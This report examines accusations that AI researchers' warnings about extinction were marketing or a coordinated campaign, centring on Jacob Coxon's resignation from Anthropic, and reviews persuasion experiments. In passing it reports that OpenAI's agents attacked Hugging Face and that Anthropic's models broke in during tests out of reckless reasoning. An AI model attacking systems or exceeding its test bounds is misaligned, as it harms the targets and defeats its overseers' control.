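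Meyer suggested a different motive for Brundage's departure. He noted that OpenAI had narrowed Brundage's job over the years and was moving his economics researchers to its new chief economist, which might have been the "final straw". Brundage had not mentioned this in his post and did not immediately answer Meyer's request for comment. It is a plausible explanation of why he resigned that month, but it has less bearing on his claim that no leading company was ready for AGI, which he said OpenAI's leaders would not find controversial.

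Critics can accuse researchers who stay of giving warnings to advertise the product, and those who leave of giving them out of resentment or ambition. Either accusation needs evidence about the particular person, such as a business plan that predates the warning or a claim that changed when the person's interests did.

### Sacks and regulatory capture

The best-known charge of commercial gain concerns Jack Clark, an executive at Anthropic, which he co-founded after leaving OpenAI with Amodei. In October 2025 he published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory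 frenzy" that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed. He had judged companies' claims for many years and thought that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Even if he was right, sincere people can support laws that happen to enrich them. Albergotti also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that Anthropic's staff were worried but thought the company benefited from the way it framed safety. Shapira thought that Anthropic, by continuing to build AI, made it seem acceptable for anyone to do so.

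Sacks repeated the charge on the *All-In* podcast in August 2026. Amodei replied that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). He said many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or applied only to the most advanced models.

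Readers can check that reply against the text of the bills without deciding whether Amodei is sincere. If he described them correctly, the bills would do little direct harm to a small startup. They could still discourage one from growing past the threshold, and a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. Sacks also argued that an AI regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China. Those predictions about the policy could be right even if Anthropic wants it for honest reasons.

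In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight, Mint reported. If so, Anthropic wanted looser rules than the bills proposed, which makes it less likely that it was trying to frighten states into adopting strict ones. But a company trying to shape regulation in its own favor might also support a bill publicly while seeking to change it privately. The amendments Anthropic asked for would be the best evidence, because they would show whether it was trying to spare itself, its smaller competitors or both.

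After Coxon resigned in September 2026, Sacks went further and called for an investigation of Anthropic. He said its planned public offering should wait until the facts were clear, according to Perfil's *David Sacks exige investigar a Anthropic y frenar su salida a bolsa*. Perfil described him as the White House's AI czar, but he had already left that post. On 14 September he told CBS News that it made no sense for Amodei to run an AI company if Amodei thought AI would end humanity. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* quotes him as saying that Amodei should explain how to make AI safe or "step aside and let someone else lead it".

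These demands are hard to reconcile with Sacks's 2025 charge. If Anthropic was exaggerating the danger for profit, the danger was a poor reason to stop the share sale, and if the danger was serious enough to stop the sale, Clark had good reason to be afraid. Sacks could answer that he was offering Amodei a choice between acting on his warnings and withdrawing them. That is a fair challenge to Amodei's consistency, but it leaves open whether the warnings are true.

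### Do the warnings help to sell AI?

One reply to the charge that the warnings are marketing is that AI companies discourage their staff from speaking. Palisade Research published interviews about the risk of human extinction with people who had worked at AI companies, and thezvi observed that such interviews tend to feature former employees. He said that cultural pressure, and sometimes a lack of permission, kept current staff quiet, especially at Anthropic. He argued that companies that wanted to spread fear would not discourage staff from speaking, and their most worried employees would not have to resign to talk. Brundage's experience supports this argument in OpenAI's case, since he complained of increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in published research.

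The argument is weaker for Anthropic. Evan Hubinger and some other employees publicly supported Coxon without resigning, and hundreds of their colleagues signed the Pacing the Frontier petition. Companies also commonly control what staff say even about subjects they want to advertise. Anthropic might welcome an essay by Clark about the future of AI but not want an engineer to describe a particular failure.

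The leavers' own statements are a better reply to the charge that their warnings were marketing. Anthropic could profit if customers believed that AI was powerful and that Anthropic was the most careful company building it. Coxon's warning might encourage the first belief, but he accused Anthropic itself of gambling with people's lives. The Center for AI Safety similarly accused Anthropic, in a statement called "MisAnthropic", of using its reputation for safety to win the confidence of investors, employees and the public. The Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl supported the statement. If that reputation is so valuable, former employees who damage it hurt the company's marketing. The charge is therefore much more plausible against executives who warn about AI in general than against leavers who criticise their own employer.

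Warnings from Anthropic's executives could also hurt the company. In the filing that companies must make before they sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It mentioned possible investigations and worse treatment in government contracts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). These risks make the warnings less attractive as a sales technique, though a company might accept them if it expected to gain more.

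*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic also told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have a legal reason to list whatever might go wrong, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that long lists of risks are common. A critic could still read the warning as an advertisement, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), a close reading of the document, concluded that Anthropic had played down the danger and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. We would not expect this if Anthropic's managers thought fear attracted investors, though they may believe it works better on customers or legislators.

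### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that Amodei and six co-founders together owned about 10 percent, worth nearly $150 billion at that price.

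To test the charge that the warnings were marketing that made Anthropic more valuable, we would need to know what the company would have been worth if its leaders had said less, and these sums don't show that. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and much of it came from customers who used its models to write code. Investors who cared only about that growth could have bought the shares without considering the warnings. Others may have bought them despite the warnings, or because the warnings convinced them that the technology was important.

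The share price also does not show whether Anthropic captured its regulators or what its founders intended when they left OpenAI about five years earlier. Evidence of regulatory capture would have to come from the laws themselves and from what they cost Anthropic's competitors. A successful listing seems about as likely whether the warnings were sincere or a sales technique, so it is almost no evidence for either. A failed listing would not have cleared the founders either, because people who plan to profit from fear can fail.

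The listing does show how much money the founders now have at stake. A law that slowed AI development could cost them billions of dollars, so Amodei appears to speak against his own interest when he asks for a slower pace. His critics can point out that Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone. According to thezvi, it told investors that pacing had to be industry-wide. If every leading company slowed down together, Anthropic could keep its place among them. Slowing down alone would hurt it much more, and would be much better evidence that its leaders believe what they say.

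## How did motive claims spread after Jacob Coxon's resignation?

Within a day of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, critics were asking who was behind his announcement. Bloggers, news sites and podcasters repeated one another's claims so openly that we can trace them almost day by day, from a thread on X to a report about a communications firm sixteen days after he resigned.

Coxon had expected people to question his motives. In the announcement, he claimed that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

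### The post and the Journal's story

Coxon posted the announcement from a park bench in San Francisco on Tuesday 8 September, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive interview with him at about the same time. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of the interview, reports that he said things could be out of control by the end of the following year. He told the Journal that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's safety work. He had found that work sincere but no longer believed any company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

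Coxon also distinguished between his two employers in his posts, and did not claim that everyone who builds AI shares his fear. Financial Express quoted him as writing that many staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but thought they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios the next day. Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, noted that he also had a Wikipedia article by then. Many of his critics took this sudden fame as a sign that someone had arranged it.

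Others attributed the reaction to Coxon's resignation to recent events. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who writes a newsletter, thought that earlier warnings had little effect, but that people became more receptive after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI announced a major mathematical result. Obsolete also credited the Hugging Face attack, and dismissed the rival explanations as "conspiracy theories from the usual suspects".

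### Thayer's thread

Later critics took most of their material from Parker Thayer's thread of 9 September. PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026), an admiring article on a conservative site, quoted it at length.

Thayer wrote that the Journal's story had appeared 18 minutes before Coxon's own post, so someone had planned the announcement in advance. Coxon's account had few followers and no earlier activity, yet it gained more than 100,000 followers within hours. The first three accounts to quote the post did so within 15 minutes. Grok, xAI's chatbot, identified them as belonging to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, all of whom work for groups that want stricter AI rules. Thayer said that one donor, an investor in Anthropic, funded all three groups.

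Thayer then reported that Coxon had received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from the Good Ventures Foundation, a charity of the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz, who has also invested in Anthropic. The fourteenth person to quote Coxon's post, 27 minutes after it appeared, worked on AI safety for Coefficient Giving, another of Moskovitz's funding bodies. Thayer also found it convenient that Senator Bernie Sanders was about to release a bill to ban superintelligence.

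Thayer was right that someone had planned the announcement, since a person who wants a newspaper to report his resignation has to speak to a reporter first. But his point about the Journal weakens his point about the quick reactions, because if the story was online 18 minutes before the post, anyone who had read it could already have been looking for Coxon's account. People who campaign for AI regulation also had an obvious reason to quote him quickly, whoever funds them.

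Sanders must have begun drafting his bill before Coxon resigned, because such a bill takes more than a day to write. He might have known that the resignation was coming, or he might have had a bill ready when a useful news story appeared. Lambert thought it was possible that Coxon's supporters had alerted some prominent politicians, and more likely that the others joined in once the issue was popular.

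PJ Media went well beyond Thayer's evidence. Its writer described the announcement as one of a series of manufactured panics, including climate change and Covid, and quoted the physicist Andrew Côté, who suggested that China wants to stop construction of American data centres. Thayer had accused people who wanted to help Democrats regulate AI. The PJ Media writer added Marxists, Islamists and the Chinese Communist Party as possible culprits, without offering evidence that any of them had been in contact with Coxon.

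### From the thread to the news

On the day of Thayer's thread, the Fox News host Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". Coxon answered, "Not at all." Peter Hasson praised the question in a post that Townhall reproduced, and directed readers to Thayer's research. Baier may have taken the idea from the thread, though he could easily have thought of it himself. Asking Coxon directly was fairer than Thayer's approach, because Coxon could reply and later evidence could contradict his answer.

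On 10 September, Townhall published a news article about the thread, the scholarship and the exchange with Baier. It called the planning behind the resignation the "first red flag" and included a post by Nathan Halberstadt, who said that Coxon came from an extreme part of the "EA cult". The article presented Coxon's denial beside the research that seemed to cast doubt on it.

The Washington Post defended Coxon, but its article also gave his critics new statements to examine. The blogger Ann Althouse quoted the article as saying that people on the right had accused him "with little evidence" of being a plant. Coxon told the newspaper that he had not worked with any organisations to promote the announcement before he posted it. Althouse replied that "work", "organizations" and "before" could all be loopholes, since he might have had help from individuals, or from organisations after he posted.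 She also argued that "little evidence" means there is some.

Her first point was good, because Coxon's statement to the Post was narrower than his answer to Baier. On her second point, quick reposts are some evidence that people knew about the announcement beforehand, but little evidence that Coxon was a plant.

### The podcast and the "playbook"

The hosts of *All-In* discussed the affair on 12 September in an episode called "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" (a psyop is an operation to manipulate public opinion). According to the French magazine L'ADN, David Sacks said that someone he knew had seen the Journal's story online 18 minutes before Coxon posted. This may not be independent confirmation of Thayer's figure, since Sacks's acquaintance might have been Thayer or someone who had read his thread. L'ADN noted that nobody could verify the figure any longer because the Journal had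 since updated the article. L'ADN itself reported that the article appeared a few hours *after* Coxon's post.

Sacks also pointed out that Kokotajlo had appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. The timing is more suggestive than the reposts, because Rogan's show has a huge audience and guests usually know the date in advance. Lambert agreed that the combination looked like a well-run media campaign. He called it "opportunistic media coordination", not a mass political campaign, and thought nobody involved had known how widely the post would spread.

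Elon Musk found the post's reach suspicious. According to L'ADN, he said he did not think a post from a new and almost inactive account had ever spread so widely. Even if he was right, the post's promoters would have found such reach as hard to arrange as to predict. Advocates for AI safety had publicised many earlier warnings with far less success.

On 15 September Goertzel added Coxon's background to the argument about timing. He said that Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House in London in 2021, before he worked in AI, and that Newspeak House had reportedly taken money from two EA funds. He also cited advice from 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, that young people should join AI companies and change them from within, which he believed Coxon had done.

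Other details of Coxon's life support part of this account. Hindustan Times reported that he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, while he was at school. As Goertzel noted, he told TIME that he hoped to do work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. So he knew the argument that AI could be catastrophic long before he joined OpenAI, and he now wants to persuade the public of it.

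The claim that Coxon joined AI companies to change them is much weaker. Hindustan Times reports that a friend tried to talk him out of working on pretraining because it could be dangerous, but he continued. He said he had assumed governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. Free Press Journal reports that he arranged to move from training models to researching how to make them safer only a week before he resigned. He would probably have made that move much earlier if he had entered the industry to reform it. If he had been planning to resign in public, he would have had little reason to make the move at all, unless he thought it would improve his story.

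Newspeak House is also weak evidence of what he believed. It was a residential college and events venue for people interested in technology and politics. Logan Graham, then an adviser to Boris Johnson, attended parties there, according to Hindustan Times. Graham now leads Anthropic's testing of models for threats to national security and has not resigned.

### The communications firm

On 24 September Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had worked with Coxon while his warning was spreading. Its reporter had a 9 September email in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview. Two people who knew about the arrangement told Pirate Wires that the firm was working with him. Asianet Newsable repeated these findings and added that they did not show that Coxon had fabricated his warnings. Neither Coxon nor the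 firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

The email was better evidence than anything in Thayer's thread because it concerned what people had done for Coxon, not just whom he knew. It also revived Thayer's slightly different claim that a well-funded operation lay behind the announcement. But the email was dated the day after the announcement, when tens of millions of people had already seen it, and a firm that works with AI safety advocates might well have offered to help at that point.

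One detail in the report suggests earlier knowledge. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, copied Pirate Wires' summary to the conservative forum Free Republic. In that summary, one source said the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works with the firm. If the source was right and the timing was deliberate, someone at the firm knew Coxon was about to resign. Soares might have told them, since Coxon says he consulted members of the AI safety community after deciding to leave. But Soares often warns about extinction in public and could have had interviews that week anyway.

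RedState, another conservative site, stated as fact that the firm had booked Soares in advance, omitting the qualification that the claim came from one source. It named two of the firm's clients, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Open Society Foundations, and cited the latter as an example of "left-wing institutional money". Asianet Newsable's account of the same report also named Timnit Gebru, who has spent years attacking the movement that Coxon supposedly represents. Since the firm works for both Yudkowsky and Gebru, it evidently does not require its clients to agree about AI.

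RedState's strongest point was about Coxon's honesty. Baier had asked about "any third parties", without limiting the question to the time before the post. If the firm was already working with Coxon when Baier interviewed him, "Not at all" was false on any ordinary reading. But the interview and the email were on the same day, and published accounts do not show which came first. Coxon may also have thought Baier was asking whether someone had prompted him to resign. Coxon or the firm could resolve much of this by saying when they first spoke.

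The table sorts the main allegations by how well the evidence supports them.

| Allegation | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon spoke to the Journal before he posted | Lambert says he arranged the story beforehand, and the Journal interviewed him | Very probably true; the 18 minutes are unverified |
| About ten people in a group chat helped to spread the post | Coxon acknowledged this to the Washington Post, according to RedState | Confirmed, but the timing is disputed |
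| He received a scholarship of about $20,000 from Moskovitz's foundation | The Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings | Plausible; Goertzel says records of the recipients no longer seem to be public |
| DEY was working with him by 9 September, despite "Not at all" | One email and two unnamed sources | Probably true; whether his answer was a lie is disputed |
| He was a plant | Inferences from the other allegations | Unsupported |

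The timing of the group chat matters for the same reason as the timing of DEY's involvement. Coxon said the chat came after the post. Lambert suspected that Coxon had shared his plan in group chats with safety advocates earlier, perhaps that morning, and asked them to spread the word. Lambert offered no evidence, but this would explain how three advocates quoted the post within 15 minutes. He also called it normal practice. Even if his guess is right, asking friends to share an announcement is very different from having them write it.

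The claim that Coxon was a plant requires evidence that someone sent him to Anthropic or paid him to resign, and no published evidence shows either. A $20,000 scholarship in 2022 might show that a foundation thought he was promising, or that he shared its concerns, but it was small compared with an OpenAI salary and he received it four years before he resigned. The claim still grew as it spread. A commenter on Althouse's blog wrote, without citing any, that there was "lots of evidence" that Coxon was still on Anthropic's payroll through a charity.

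### How the claims changed as they travelled

Thayer began with filings and timestamps, which other people could in principle check, and concluded from them that there was a "well-funded PR operation". Later writers mostly repeated his conclusion along with a few of the facts. When Baier asked Coxon about it, he denied working with anyone. After that, any sign of help, however ordinary, could suggest that he had lied as well as that he was part of a coordinated effort. This made the DEY email much bigger news than it would have been if he had told Baier that friends and a publicist were helping with interviews.

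Repetition also made the evidence look stronger than it was. By late September a reader could have seen the quick reposts mentioned in Thayer's thread, Townhall, PJ Media and accounts of *All-In*, but all four reported the same observation. The DEY story was new evidence, but RedState presented it as a test of whether the "lone whistleblower" story had ever been true. Coxon himself had rejected that label, because he had revealed no company secrets and thought he was only saying publicly what AI researchers say in private.

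Corrections had less effect. L'ADN reported that no independent investigation had found a psychological operation, but also that people were constantly repeating Sacks's points on social media. Few people who share a suspicious coincidence have a reason to revisit it when someone offers an innocent explanation.

### Four months or two?

Reports of how long Coxon worked at Anthropic differ. He told Axios he had been there four months. Townhall wrote the next day that "by most accounts" it was less than two months, and reproduced a post by Jordan Schachtel, who claimed that a photograph of Coxon at a machine-learning conference on 8 July proved it. Schachtel had previously corrected the claim, but then withdrew the correction. Goertzel gave a range of six weeks to four months.

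The disagreement over when Coxon joined Anthropic has little bearing on most of what he said, because his claims also drew on three years in the industry, mostly at OpenAI. It matters more for what he could know about Anthropic and for whether he is truthful, since he misstated a simple fact about himself if Schachtel was right. Anthropic could settle the question by giving his start date. Without that date, Coxon's own statement is better evidence than an inference from a photograph, though he has an interest in seeming experienced.

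### One fact about shares, two readings

Axios reported that Coxon "gave up his equity to leave the company", two months before it would have vested. Critics and supporters used this fact for opposite purposes. Coxon emphasised that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Pearl repeated that point, which answers the charge that Coxon was advertising for his employer. But RedState wrote that he had "no financial skin in the game at Anthropic", as though this made him less credible.

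Coxon resigned two months before he would have owned shares in Anthropic. Without them, he had one less conflict of interest, because he would not lose money on shares if the company was damaged. But giving up the shares is better evidence about his motives, since someone who wanted both money and attention could have waited until November and had both. Coxon said the cost of leaving had barely affected his decision, according to Free Press Journal.

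Coxon kept equity in OpenAI, so a warning that hurt only Anthropic might have helped a competitor in which he had a stake. But he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, and the slowdown he wanted would probably reduce the value of both.

### What his colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger's reply helped Coxon's credibility more than any argument about his motives did. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Hubinger agreed with Coxon and said Anthropic had no plan yet. More exactly, Hubinger wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not on track to find one. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He later added that he thought the risk from current models was low, and that his worry was superintelligence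 that might arise once AI systems began to improve themselves.

Other researchers said similar things. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps in the next few years. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 percent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to Free Press Journal.

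These replies are excellent evidence for Coxon's claim that some of the people building AI sincerely fear it, because they come from people who build AI and fear it. It matters little that they had read his post or knew one another, since each was describing his own beliefs. Hubinger's timescale was longer than Coxon's, however, since his "next decade" runs until 2036 and Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade. Lambert, who has friends throughout the industry, thought that a substantial group at the leading companies shared Coxon's views, but perhaps not a majority.

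The replies are much weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because Hubinger, Marks and Coxon probably relied on much of the same research.

Some critics treated the replies as further evidence of coordination. Sacks pointed out that Hubinger had replied in less than two hours, and Townhall warned that fear had become a "genius marketing tactic" for AI companies. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and securities rules restrict what a company's staff can safely say during such a period. Hall (2026) observed in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's post. A company trying to attract investors would hardly have a senior researcher tell them that it had no plan for controlling its future products.

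### Critics who answered the warning itself

Lambert defended Coxon's sincerity but disagreed with him about extinction, which Lambert considered too improbable to be worth discussing. He thought it more useful to debate biological risks or attacks on critical infrastructure. He objected mainly to the idea that AI would soon improve itself without limit. He expected AI to speed up research, but thought that human decisions, competition for computing power and the models' uneven abilities would keep the gains much smaller than Coxon and Hubinger feared.

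He also doubted the judgement of people inside the companies. He thought many of them, especially at Anthropic, seemed out of touch and full of "religious energy", and that being right about AI so often had made them overconfident. This is close to attributing a motive, but he used it to explain why sincere people might make a particular mistake, and he gave separate reasons for thinking it was a mistake. His argument about self-improvement therefore doesn't depend on his description of Anthropic's staff.

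The security experts Hall interviewed concentrated on what AI systems had already done. Coxon had told Wired that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack helped persuade him to speak. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits replied that the incidents so far had generally been security failures, and that better security practices might be a more attainable place to start than alignment. He declined to predict the future. But Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, warned that existing defences were designed for human attackers, who have to sleep, and that thousands of coordinated agents could eventually find a way through.

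Anthropic's account of its incidents moved in Coxon's direction that week. In July it had described three break-ins by its models during tests more as operational failures than as alignment failures. After it found a fourth, it said that mistakes in the test setups had made the break-ins possible, but that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to go ahead. Dinaburg's remedy would address the mistakes in the setups. Coxon and Lambert's disagreement is closer to whether the recklessness would become more dangerous in a more capable model. Researchers can investigate that by testing models, without knowing who booked Coxon's interviews.

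## What do experiments show about alleged motives and belief?

Critics who publicised Jacob Coxon's ties to effective altruism presumably expected some readers to believe him less. Psychologists have tested similar expectations since the 1950s, usually by giving people a message, telling some of them about a possible bias in the speaker, and measuring how much each group agrees with the message. Such information often lowers belief but rarely eliminates the message's effect, and some allegations lower belief far more than others.

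### Expected and unexpected warnings

In a 1978 experiment, Eagly, Wood and Chaiken described a pollution dispute in a small Western town. The town's main industry could change its waste disposal drastically and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk permanently ruining a river. Participants read part of a speech by a lawyer who was running for mayor and took the environmental side. In some versions he had ties to industry, and in others to environmental groups. His audience also varied, from company workers to environmentalists and people whose businesses relied on tourism.

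Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, a master's thesis that followed up the experiment, explains the two kinds of bias it tested. A lawyer with an environmental background might sincerely misjudge the facts (a "knowledge bias"), and a lawyer speaking to environmentalists might tell them what they wanted to hear (a "reporting bias"). Participants thought the first lawyer was sincere and the second was not, but both persuaded them less than a lawyer who took the same position despite his background or his audience's wishes.

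Critics have accused departing AI researchers of both knowledge bias and reporting bias. Goertzel alleged knowledge bias when he accepted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt but traced it to a long-held ideology. Townhall hinted at reporting bias when it asked what Coxon stood to gain. If people react to Coxon as they did to the lawyer, either charge could weaken his warning, and vouching for his sincerity would answer only the charge of reporting bias.

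The experiment also suggests why critics cared about when Coxon became worried. People expect a warning from a "long-time AGI doomer" but not from a pretraining researcher.

Wood's own experiment produced weaker results. She had 288 female psychology students read two interviews with an invented student. In the first, he strongly supported or opposed unlimited freedom of speech. In the second, he argued for or against restricting pornography on campus, always taking the side the reader had opposed beforehand. His position was unexpected if, for example, he supported free speech but wanted restrictions. Another group was not told his views on free speech.

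Participants rated Jim as more biased and less objective when he took the expected position, but no less sincere. According to Wood's discussion, they also moved less towards his view. This effect on opinions was only marginally significant overall, and in one sentence of her results Wood reports the opposite effect. That sentence is probably a mistake, since she writes in the discussion that the findings replicated the earlier experiment, but it is another reason not to rely heavily on the result.

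Jim was less persuasive when he argued in line with his known bias than when he argued against it, but neither result differed reliably from his persuasiveness in the group that knew nothing about his views. Wood cites a similar result from an earlier experiment by Koeske and Crano, in which a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive. If the same is true of Coxon, the label "doomer" might take away the extra credibility he would get from taking an unexpected side and leave him about as persuasive as someone readers knew nothing about.

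Participants also remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when his position was unexpected than when they knew nothing about him. Perhaps they trusted him because his position was surprising, and so paid less attention to what he said. A warning from an industry insider might likewise persuade readers partly because it is unexpected, without their examining the reasons for it.

### What suspicion does to judgement

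*The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) defines the bias as a tendency to infer someone's lasting character from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain. For example, a reader might infer from Rosie Campbell's departure from OpenAI that she was disloyal, although the company had dissolved her team.

Suspicion can reduce this bias. In some experiments, people who suspected a hidden motive thought harder about the possible causes of someone's behaviour and were slower to judge their character. They were still willing to judge firmly once they learned something that made the other explanations less plausible. Ideally, readers of Thayer's thread about Coxon would do roughly the same. Its timestamps might prompt them to consider several explanations, and the later email from the communications firm would make some of those explanations more likely.

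In other experiments, background information that raised suspicion could make participants think less of someone even when they were not convinced that a hidden motive had influenced the person's behaviour. This happened particularly when participants believed that the person's actions or motives could affect them. A warning that AI might kill everyone concerns its readers personally, so an insinuation about Coxon's motives could damage his reputation without persuading anyone that it was true.

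But people can think less of a person and still believe what the person says. Someone could finish Townhall's article disliking Coxon and still worry about superintelligence. To find out whether an alleged motive makes a warning less believable, researchers have to ask people whether they believe the warning.

### Attacks on motives, competence and data

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) tested this directly in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*. They ran the same experiment on 439 American college students and then on 199 adults from an online panel. Each participant rated twelve scientific claims about medicine, energy or climate that were either invented or chosen for being unfamiliar. Half the claims appeared alone, and the others were each followed by a sentence criticising the research or the scientist.

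One claim was that a Dr Martinez had found that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Participants rated claims from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose) and were told to judge the truth of the claim, not the researcher. The table shows how far each criticism moved the average rating, compared with the same claims on their own. Negative numbers mean people believed the claim less.

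| Criticism | Example | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed data | The study had no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| Fraud in this study | Investigators found that Martinez made up some of its data | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| Fraud in an earlier study | Investigators found that he made up data in another paper | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| Conflict of interest | He had worked for the powder's maker as a paid consultant for over eight years | −0.59 | −0.83 |
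| Poor education | His degree came from a university with very low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Sloppiness | Many researchers in his field think he is sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

The conflict of interest lowered belief about as much as a flaw in the study did. The first four criticisms all had a clear effect, but the differences between them were too small to be reliable. Neither attack on the scientist's competence had a detectable effect in either experiment.

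A shift of 0.59 points is moderate. When one of the claims appeared alone, students gave it an average rating of 3.03, slightly on the favourable side of the scale's 3.5 midpoint. A typical conflict of interest would move that rating to about 3.6, which is slightly unfavourable. Most people would become less sure of the claim without rejecting it outright.

The participants' reaction may have been reasonable, because they had only Martinez's word to go on. It is harder to justify why the charge of sloppiness did not lower their belief, since careless researchers are also more likely to announce false results. Barnes and colleagues suggest that attacks on a person's integrity or goodwill may reduce trust more than attacks on ability do. Another possible explanation is that the fraud charge was stronger, because an ethics committee had established it, while only the opinion of other researchers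 supported the charge of sloppiness.

The researchers had expected an accusation of fraud in the study itself to do the most damage, because it discredits both the scientist and the data. It did no more damage than criticism of the data alone. They suggest that one serious attack may leave little trust to lose. If so, a critic who already has a good answer to a warning may gain little by adding an allegation about the person who gave the warning.

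These results suggest that some charges against leavers would do more damage than others. Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund is the closest match to Martinez's consultancy. Anthropic's statement that Mrinank Sharma was not its head of safety is closer to an attack on competence and might have had little effect on belief. The only conflicts of interest that Barnes and colleagues tested were financial, so the table does not include the charge of ideology.

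Specialists may also react differently from the public. Barnes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the quality of a researcher's methods affected credibility much more than the source of funding did. They thought its results might differ from theirs partly because scientists and non-scientists judge research differently. If they are right, Thayer's findings about scholarships and friendships would probably influence other AI researchers less than they influenced readers who cannot assess the technical arguments.

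### Open advocacy

Several researchers who left their companies openly campaign for new rules. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether people distrust experts who take sides. They showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him, according to *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers. The posts varied in their degree of advocacy. ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reported that in five cases out of six, advocacy harmed neither Wilson's credibility nor that of his colleagues.

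This is encouraging for Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon, who openly want governments to act. But nobody accused Wilson of hiding anything, whereas Coxon's critics claimed that he had concealed a campaign and quoted his "Not at all" to Bret Baier as evidence. People might accept an expert who argues for a policy and still distrust one who seems to have denied receiving help.

Party politics seems to damage credibility more than advocacy in general. Americans who rated invented academics found the politically neutral ones most credible. Ratings fell further as the academics' political posts became stronger, whether left or right, and fell most among people on the opposite side. Thayer's claim that Coxon's announcement was meant to help Democrats could therefore have hurt Coxon's credibility among Republicans more than the claim that he wanted regulation.

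### Suspicion in the form of a question

A critic can also raise a suspicion without asserting it. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argued that leading questions may mislead people who overhear them. Listeners normally assume that a questioner has some basis for asking, so they may treat the question itself as evidence. The answer may also mislead them, because people trying to cooperate with a questioner can give replies that seem to confirm what the question implied.

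On this account, when Baier asked Coxon about third parties, some viewers might have inferred that he had evidence of outside help. Coxon's denial would then have had to overcome that impression. The title of the *All-In* episode, "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?", could have had a similar effect on people who never listened to it.

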